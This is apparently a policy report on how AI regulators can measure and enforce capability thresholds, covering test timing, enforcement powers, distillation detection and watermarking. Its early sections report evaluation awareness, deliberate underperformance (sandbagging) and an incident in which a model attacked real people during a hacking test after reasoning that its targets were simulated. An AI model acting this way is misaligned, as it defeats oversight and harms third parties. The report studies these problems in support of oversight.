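The 96 per cent figure doesn't show how often Mythos 5.2 behaved differently, because a model can consider that it is in a test and still do what it would have done anyway. Anthropic has tried to get closer to measuring the effect on behaviour by using tools that read a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that these tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about which way the choices changed, or by how much.

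It isn't obvious whether models behave better or worse in safety tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested had no significant effect, but telling it what the test was for substantially improved its results if the description was right and substantially worsened them if it was wrong.

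These are mostly tests of alignment, which examine how a model tends to behave, whereas capability tests examine what it can do. A model that detects an alignment test can behave better than usual, so good behaviour there is weak evidence. But detecting a capability test doesn't let a model fake an exploit that a program then runs successfully. As long as testers rule out cheating, a high capability score is valid even if the model recognised the test in every case. A low score is still in doubt, because the model might have held back.

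An incident at AISI suggests that suspecting a simulation doesn't always make a model hold back. In July 2026, during a hacking test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks nothing is real. The case for doing so is even stronger when testing capability, since the model's beliefs about the target don't change whether an attack works.

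### Deliberate underperformance

Testers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises AISI's findings as of January 2026, after two years of research on more than 30 systems. Some models could underperform strategically when prompted to, but there was no evidence yet that any had tried it spontaneously. These findings predate all the Mythos models, so they offer only modest reassurance about those models.

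Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. One limitation it lists is that the models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognize tests more often, than the company believes.

Looking for sandbagging in a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. AISI has also compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging in an auditing game, in which one team prepares models that may be hiding an ability and another team tries to identify which ones are.

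Fine-tuning offers a more direct check. If a model already has a skill but withholds it, training on a few correct solutions should raise its score much faster than if it has to learn the skill from nothing. A sudden jump suggests that the ability was already there, which is mainly what the regulator needs to know. It doesn't prove that the model was sandbagging, since it may have misunderstood the format. Anyone can run this check on an open-weight model, but testers need the developer's help to run it on a hosted one.

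Developers who deliberately hold down their models' test scores are probably a more immediate concern for enforcement than deceptive models. A company that wants to stay below a threshold can get a low score without lying, by allowing the model few attempts, giving it only basic software and stopping the test early.

### Testing before the next release

Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July. It published the results on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). Moonshot had announced the stronger Kimi K3 the day before, so GLM-5.2 had already lost its lead among Chinese models when the assessment appeared. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four weeks later.

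CAISI wasn't slow for a public body, but if testing had been a condition of release, it would have needed those three weeks before 16 June. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks for safety work, a week less than CAISI had needed for the previous model.

Hosted models also change quickly. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later, on 9 November. METR (2026) published an evaluation of Mythos 5.2 on the day of its release, but based it on observations of an early snapshot from 23 September. Testing a snapshot lets outside evaluators finish by the release date, but the developer may have trained the model further in the seven weeks between.

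Human review usually delays testers more than computing time does, because it is harder to speed up. At two hours each, the 898 tasks in ExploitGym would take 75 days run one after another, but about 18 hours on 100 machines. If an expert needed 15 minutes to check each transcript for cheating, one pass would take over five weeks of full-time work. AISI warns that such checks slow its results, and that rapid releases may leave outside testers too little time to do them properly. It uses an AI monitor to help, but the monitor misses some cases.

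Sometimes testers also have to build the test. The results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out on 22 May, more than six weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The delay did little damage because Anthropic had withheld the model. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, copies would have spread before anyone had a good public measurement of the model's most dangerous skill.

### Reaching the developer

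Even a timely and accurate finding about a model's capabilities helps enforce a rule only if someone can act on it. A regulator can fine the developer of an open-weight model but can't recall the copies. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that this is why open-weight models were not covered by the US licence requirement for weights. Measuring an open model's capabilities after release can still warn defenders and inform decisions about the next version.

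The developer of a hosted model can withdraw or repair it at any time, as Anthropic did in June. But outsiders usually need the developer's permission to test it thoroughly. In September, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had given similar American organisations access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, but not AISI. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out. AISI evidently regained access for Mythos 5.2, since its December results include a pre-release version, but Anthropic decided whether to grant it.

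Developers can also influence what testers publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary on Mythos 5.2. METR still published embarrassing results under both arrangements, as the cheating figures show. But a regulator could hardly base a fine on a report whose wording the accused company had approved.

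### The enforcement record to December 2026

| Measure | Kind | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Law, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Formal requests for information; no fine reported |
| California's SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | Developers owe published plans and incident reports; the state can seek penalties |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, not yet in effect | No case is possible before January 2027 |
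| US reviews before release | Voluntary | A company that declines breaks no rule |
| Company thresholds | Promises | OpenAI delayed Astra for several weeks |
| US letter on Fable and Mythos | Order on named models | Imposed on 12 June, withdrawn on 30 June |

The European Union has the strongest powers. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists them under the AI Act: the AI Office can demand documents (Article 91), obtain access to a model and evaluate it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). On 24 August it sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). These requests are enforcement, but they use the mildest of the four powers. No public case yet shows the EU penalising a developer because of what a test found its model could do.

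Staffing will limit how many such cases there can be. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers began. If six people could evaluate a model in three weeks, the whole unit could handle about a hundred a year. That would cover the leading developers' main releases but not the thousands of fine-tuned versions that others make from them. The AI Office also has to find out when something has gone wrong. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

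California's law also gives capability thresholds some legal force. It requires the largest developers to follow their published plans, which include how they judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. To win, the state would have to prove that a company broke a plan it wrote itself, and the company could easily dispute whether a model met a threshold as loose as "significantly help". The law is in force, but that doesn't show that the state has tried to bring such a case.

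The American reviews before release provide useful information, since companies can give testers access that no law yet requires, but they create no enforceable requirements. The June letter on Fable and Mythos did bind a developer, but it was a control tied to an artifact.

OpenAI's delay of Astra is the clearest example of a voluntary threshold changing what a developer did. It shows that staff can apply such a threshold to a real model and accept a delay. It is weak evidence of how a threshold would work at a developer that wants to avoid finding that its model has crossed it.

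### Matching the consequence to the evidence

Defenders of capability-based rules can reply that controls tied to artifacts also require judgement. A wrong assumption about how efficiently the processors ran would make the estimate of Olmo 3's training compute about 65 per cent too high. Under the Diffusion Rule, officials would have had to decide how much compute it took to match the best open-weight model. The June letter relied on the government's own view of how dangerous two products were.

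The reply is fair, but the errors differ greatly in size. METR's highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 24 times its lowest. Regulators can count operations far more accurately than they can measure capability. But even an accurate count may be a poor guide to it, as with the student models that fall well below every threshold.

How accurate a test must be depends on what follows from it. Suppose testers put the probability that a model is dangerous at *p*. A measure brings a net benefit *B* if the model is dangerous, and costs *C* if it is harmless. The measure is worth taking when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

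*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The table applies this to three consequences, with invented costs and benefits.

| Consequence | Cost if harmless | Benefit if dangerous | Worth taking when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the result and secure the weights | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Hold back the weights until tests finish | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| Ban the model permanently | 50 | 80 | 38% |

A test that leaves a 15 per cent chance that a model is dangerous would justify the first two measures but not a ban. The real numbers are very uncertain, but the ordering is plausible. Reporting and security requirements impose little burden, and a regulator can lift them later. A temporary hold on weights is a heavier burden, but release is irreversible, so waiting is valuable even when the evidence is weak. A ban takes a useful product from everyone, and if breaking it is a crime, a court will want much firmer proof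 than a score that changes with the prompt.

Reddie similarly favours layering imperfect measures, including safeguards, monitoring, checks on users and government oversight, to make misuse harder rather than eliminate it. The EU's four powers already increase roughly in severity, from requesting documents to imposing a fine.

A serious weakness of graded duties is that they can punish careful testing. If a high score brings new obligations, the developer that tries hardest to elicit a model's capabilities is the most likely to incur them. OpenAI took on heavier duties by finding that Astra was Critical, and a company that tested less thoroughly might have found nothing. A law can reduce this problem by requiring every large developer to do a minimum amount of testing, such as making a set number of attempts, testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and doing some fine-tuning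 if the weights will become public. It can also let the regulator repeat the tests and make inadequate testing a violation in itself.

That approach needs a way to decide who must test before anyone knows what their model can do. Heim and Koessler propose using training compute as the first filter, but a small developer who builds a narrow, dangerous model would still escape the testing requirement. A regulator could catch such a model only by testing it after release, when the duty to report might still help but the duty to secure the weights would come too late.

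## Rules that follow lineage, developer or use

A regulator doesn't need to measure a model's abilities if the law depends on which models it descends from, which company made it, or what someone does with it.

A lineage rule extends the controls on a model to whatever developers derive from it. A fine-tuned version of a controlled model, or a student model trained on its outputs, would inherit its legal status, so re-deriving a capability in these ways would not take it outside the rule. The rule would still not cover models built from published methods alone or models whose descent nobody can prove.

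### New York's distillation clause

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE bill, would have applied to some distilled models. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if its own compute cost was above $5 million.

Suppose DeepSeek's student with 32 billion weights had learned from a teacher above that threshold. At the Olmo team's speed and price, training the student's base model would have cost about $6.4 million and fine-tuning it about $2,300. The bill counted only the "final training run", which was probably the fine-tuning, so the student would have been far below the $5 million minimum.

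Even the developer of a student model above the minimum might have had no duties, because the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The clause would therefore mainly have covered small models that the largest developers distilled from their own large ones.

The definition of distillation also left gaps. It covered "supervised learning" in which a larger model or its output trains a smaller model with similar capabilities. It would not have covered a student model as large as its teacher, and probably not one whose teacher only graded its attempts during reinforcement learning. American developers rarely publish the size of their models, so a regulator might not have known which of two models was larger.

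Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendments removed the distillation clause and copied California's definition almost word for word. The clause never took effect, so its removal is little evidence of whether it would have worked. Under the final text from the New York State Senate (2026), the office that administers the law must publish an annual report from 2028 with any changes it recommends, which could include a new distillation clause.

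### Licence terms and controls on outputs

Contracts already contain lineage rules. The leading American developers forbid customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models, but a contract binds only those who accept it. SenseTime bought its transcripts from vendors, and a developer that distils from a Chinese model trained on Claude's outputs may never have dealt with Anthropic.

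Open-weight licences have similar terms. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) mentions Meta's rule that products using its model must display "Built with Meta Llama 3". For Llama 3.1, Meta let developers train other models on its outputs if the new models' names began with "Llama". DeepSeek built one of its distilled models on Llama 3.1 and named it DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

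The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China warn that users can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They compare such models with the Chinese network equipment that Congress set aside $5 billion to remove, though that equipment was easier for inspectors to find than a renamed model would be.

Governments could also control a model's answers as exports. Just Security argues that US law already does so for some answers, because the law defines controlled technical information by its content, not by who or what wrote it. The exporter would probably be the company that runs the model. Civil liability is strict, so the company could be liable even if a user had tricked the model into answering.

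Published information is exempt, but an answer that combines scattered facts into new guidance may not be. The article recommends strict rules for the most sensitive technologies and looser rules for others, taking into account what foreign models can already supply.

Such a rule would do little against distillation, since the campaigns against Claude mostly collected ordinary coding and reasoning answers, which aren't controlled technical data. To restrict those answers, the government would have to license access to the whole model, as it briefly did with Fable and Mythos. It could also treat the student model as a product of American technology, as export law already does with some foreign-made chips, but it would then have to prove which model the student was distilled from.

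### Testing for descent

If a developer fine-tuned someone else's weights, comparing the two sets of weights usually reveals it. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so the two sets remain far more alike than those of models trained from different random starting weights. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) point out in *TokenPrint* that such comparisons require access to the weights and mostly assume that one model inherited the other's. These comparisons can't connect a student model to its teacher if the student started from different weights.

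Kuditipudi and colleagues devised a test for whether a model with hidden weights was fine-tuned from a particular developer's model. A model predicts text from late in its training better than text from early on, so the original developer checks whether the suspect model better predicts passages that came later in the original training run. Developers normally shuffle their data, so an unrelated model would show this pattern only by chance, and the developer can calculate the exact probability of that. Across over 40 fine-tuned models, the probability was at most about one in 100 million for all but six. The test requires the original training records, which a regulator would have to get from the developer.

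Similar behaviour is weaker evidence of lineage. Wu and colleagues gave 32 open-weight models the same 250 prompts and compared each model's 20 most likely next tokens. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.48 between models trained separately on identical data, 0.39 between fine-tuned models and their bases, and 0.22 between models with no known relationship. The first two averages come from only three pairs each, but Kuditipudi and colleagues also found that separate models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. A regulator relying on similarity might wrongly treat two companies' models as related when the companies had only used the same public dataset.

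Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, reduce this problem by comparing the suspect with an earlier version of itself. They score each possible teacher by

*score* = ℓ(earlier version) − ℓ(suspect)

where ℓ measures how badly a model predicts that teacher's answers. A high score means that the suspect has become much better at predicting them. When the researchers knew that the true teacher was among four candidates, the method identified it for all 19 of the students they had trained.

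It is harder to tell whether any of the candidates was the suspect's teacher. The test detected distillation in 13 of the 19 students. The researchers also ran the test with the true teacher removed from the candidates. It wrongly identified another model as the teacher in none of the 19 cases when they had calibrated it on other students of the true teacher, and in five when they had not.

The method also depends heavily on access to the teacher's reasoning. For public models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, it identified the right teacher every time with R1's full output and never with the final answers alone. American developers hide their models' reasoning to deter distillers, so only they could properly test whether another model was distilled from one of theirs.

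Rawat and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-OSS, OpenAI's own open-weight model. It identified two Chinese models, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ, as the most likely teachers, which a careless regulator could have taken as proof that OpenAI had copied DeepSeek. The researchers don't trust the result, because the only earlier OpenAI model they could use for comparison was GPT-2 XL, from 2019, and both Chinese models may have learned from OpenAI's o1.

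### Watermarks that leave traces in a student

A developer can make descent easier to prove by watermarking its model's answers. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a model often has several equally good words to choose from and normally picks one at random. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice. Readers don't notice a difference, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match it. Anthropic began watermarking new Claude models in August 2026 to comply with the EU AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated text.

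A student model trained on marked text picks up a diluted version of the mark, according to *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026). The mark doesn't stop the student from learning. In *TextSeal* (2026), students improved about as much on school mathematics from watermarked answers as from unmarked ones. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) reports that the mark can also pass through the teacher's scores alone, to a student that never sees the teacher's text. This would help against developers that use a rival's model only as a grader.

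In the Meta paper *Watermark Basins* (2026), Chang, Elsahar and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They collected text from each suspect and compared it with the teacher's text under the real key and 999 decoy keys. If the text matches the real key better than nearly all the decoys, the suspect probably learned from the teacher's marked answers. The table shows how many of 1,200 students the test detected at each watermark setting.

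| Watermark window (tokens) | Caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Caught at a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 79% |
| 2 | 78% | 66% |
| 3 | 65% | 45% |

All the students had learned mathematics from a single teacher, and in the main experiment all their training examples were marked. When a tenth or less of the examples were marked, the test did no better than chance. It also did badly when the testers checked answers on a different subject. With the easiest setting, it caught only 5 per cent of the mathematics students from their answers about code.

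Further fine-tuning can also hide the mark. After the researchers fine-tuned the students on clean reasoning data, the test detected the mark in 1 per cent of them at the easiest setting, while their mathematics scores rose by almost five points. A developer could therefore remove most of the visible evidence just by improving its model in this way. Further reinforcement learning, however, left the mark detectable.

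Code is a weak point for the watermark because it allows fewer choices of wording, and Anthropic says it generally carries less of the watermark than some other kinds of text. Extractors particularly wanted Claude's coding answers. Alibaba's campaign also took place before the watermark was introduced.

### One thousand models, twenty descendants

A test of whether a model learned from a particular teacher, like a detector of extractors' accounts, can raise many false alarms even at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. Suppose a regulator uses the watermark's three-token setting to test 1,000 models, 20 of which learned from that teacher.

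| | 1% false-positive rate | 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Descendants caught | 13 | 9 |
| Descendants missed | 7 | 11 |
| Other models wrongly flagged | About 10 | About 1 |
| Chance that a flagged model is a descendant | 57% | 90% |

At the 1 per cent rate, more than four in ten of the flagged models would not be descendants. The stricter test would wrongly flag far fewer models but miss over half the descendants.

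The regulator would do better to test fewer models. If account records or other evidence narrowed the list to 200 models that still included all 20 descendants, the looser test would catch the same 13 and wrongly flag about two, so 88 per cent of flagged models would be descendants. A positive result from testing the full list of 1,000 would be a good reason to demand a company's training records but a poor basis for a fine.

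### Entity-based regulation

A rule that applies to a company covers all its models, however it made them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest covering any developer that spent over $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current one. Such a company couldn't escape its duties by distilling a large model into a small one. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train but outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding.

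This approach also spares regulators from deciding when a modified model becomes a new one. The rules could require a covered company to report at regular intervals on any major new capability in any of its systems, and whenever it made a decision likely to add one. They could also cover risks outside any single model, such as the theft of a training secret or sabotage by an employee. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous.

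A company might try to split its spending among several subsidiaries. One proposal is for regulators to treat firms under common control as one, which should be workable, particularly as so few companies are at the frontier. New York's law similarly adds affiliates' revenue to a developer's own.

Smaller companies are a much greater problem. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was far below the $500 million at which New York's and California's strictest duties begin, and pretraining GLM-5 probably cost a tiny fraction of the proposed $1 billion threshold. But Z.ai later published GLM-5.3, which has advanced hacking skills. A threshold low enough to cover Z.ai would also cover many harmless companies.

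Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to models far behind the frontier, and admit that for those models "we do not have any very good answer". They still think the largest developers would need special rules, because new dangers would probably appear there first.

Strict rules for some firms can also move business to others. Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru found in 2018 that lenders outside the banking system nearly doubled their share of US mortgages between 2007 and 2015. They attributed about 60 per cent of that growth to heavier regulation of banks. AI customers could similarly move to developers below the threshold, especially if those developers give their models away.

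A law that covers foreign developers is still hard to enforce against them. New York's law applies to models operating in the state, wherever their makers are, but the state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets. The federal government has put Z.ai on the Entity List, which may have slowed the company down but didn't stop it from making GLM-5.3.

The state laws also require fairly little of the companies they do cover. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, observes in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. New York's original bill came closer because it would have banned deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but according to Cooley, the amendments removed that ban too.

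Under the final law, a developer may ignore the risk from information that is already public in similar form, but not if the only public source is another AI model. A developer therefore can't use a rival's unsafe release as an excuse for weak safeguards.

### Rules on use and physical bottlenecks

A law against breaking into computers applies equally to someone using Mythos, GLM-5.3 or no AI at all. Rules on harmful acts, and on the materials and weaknesses that attackers rely on, therefore still apply when someone uses a re-derived model, even if no other rule covers the model itself. They are meant to prevent harm without restricting the capability.

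Rules on use can be expensive because they bind so many people. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments from businesses using AI in decisions about jobs, loans and other services. They argue that a company might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad. Criminal law is narrower, but it mostly deters people who expect to be caught.

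Physical bottlenecks can stop people whom the law doesn't deter. Someone who wants to make a virus from a model's instructions still needs DNA, which laboratories usually order from specialised companies. Many of these companies compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Members of the industry's screening consortium do this voluntarily, and have estimated that they control about 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis capacity.

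Screening has serious gaps. In 2024 researchers at MIT reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled their orders for disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft showed that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. Suppliers can get screening software free, so the main cost is expert time to review suspicious orders. But where screening is voluntary, buyers can look for a supplier that doesn't do it, and laboratories can increasingly make short pieces of DNA on their own machines.

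Drug enforcement gives some idea of how long a physical bottleneck can hold. In 1995 US authorities cut off major suppliers of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. The economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia found that the drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent, and related hospital admissions halved. The price returned to normal within four months, and purity and admissions were close to their earlier levels within 18 months. DNA might be harder to replace than those chemicals, since fewer people know how to make it, but a restriction on one source will probably need updating as others appear.

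For hacking, the equivalent is to fix weaknesses before attackers can use them. Ball and Ramakrishnan say the wide spread of dangerous capabilities would justify massive investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient, including wide use of frontier AI for defence.

Organisations have plenty of room to patch faster. GLM-5.3 can build attacks within hours, but Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch was available to fix half of the critical flaws known to be under attack.

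Deadlines may speed up fixes. Since 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA has published a list of flaws that attackers are already using, and federal civilian agencies must fix new ones, normally within two weeks. In 2024 the security company Bitsight found that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix listed flaws and 621 days to fix others. The list includes the most urgent flaws and most organisations aren't bound by its deadlines, so the deadlines don't explain all of the difference.

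Faster patching has its own risks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. Organisations that install updates quickly therefore need to test them on a few machines first and be able to reverse them. Some hospital and factory equipment no longer receives patches, so its owners have to isolate or replace it, which can cost far more than installing an update.
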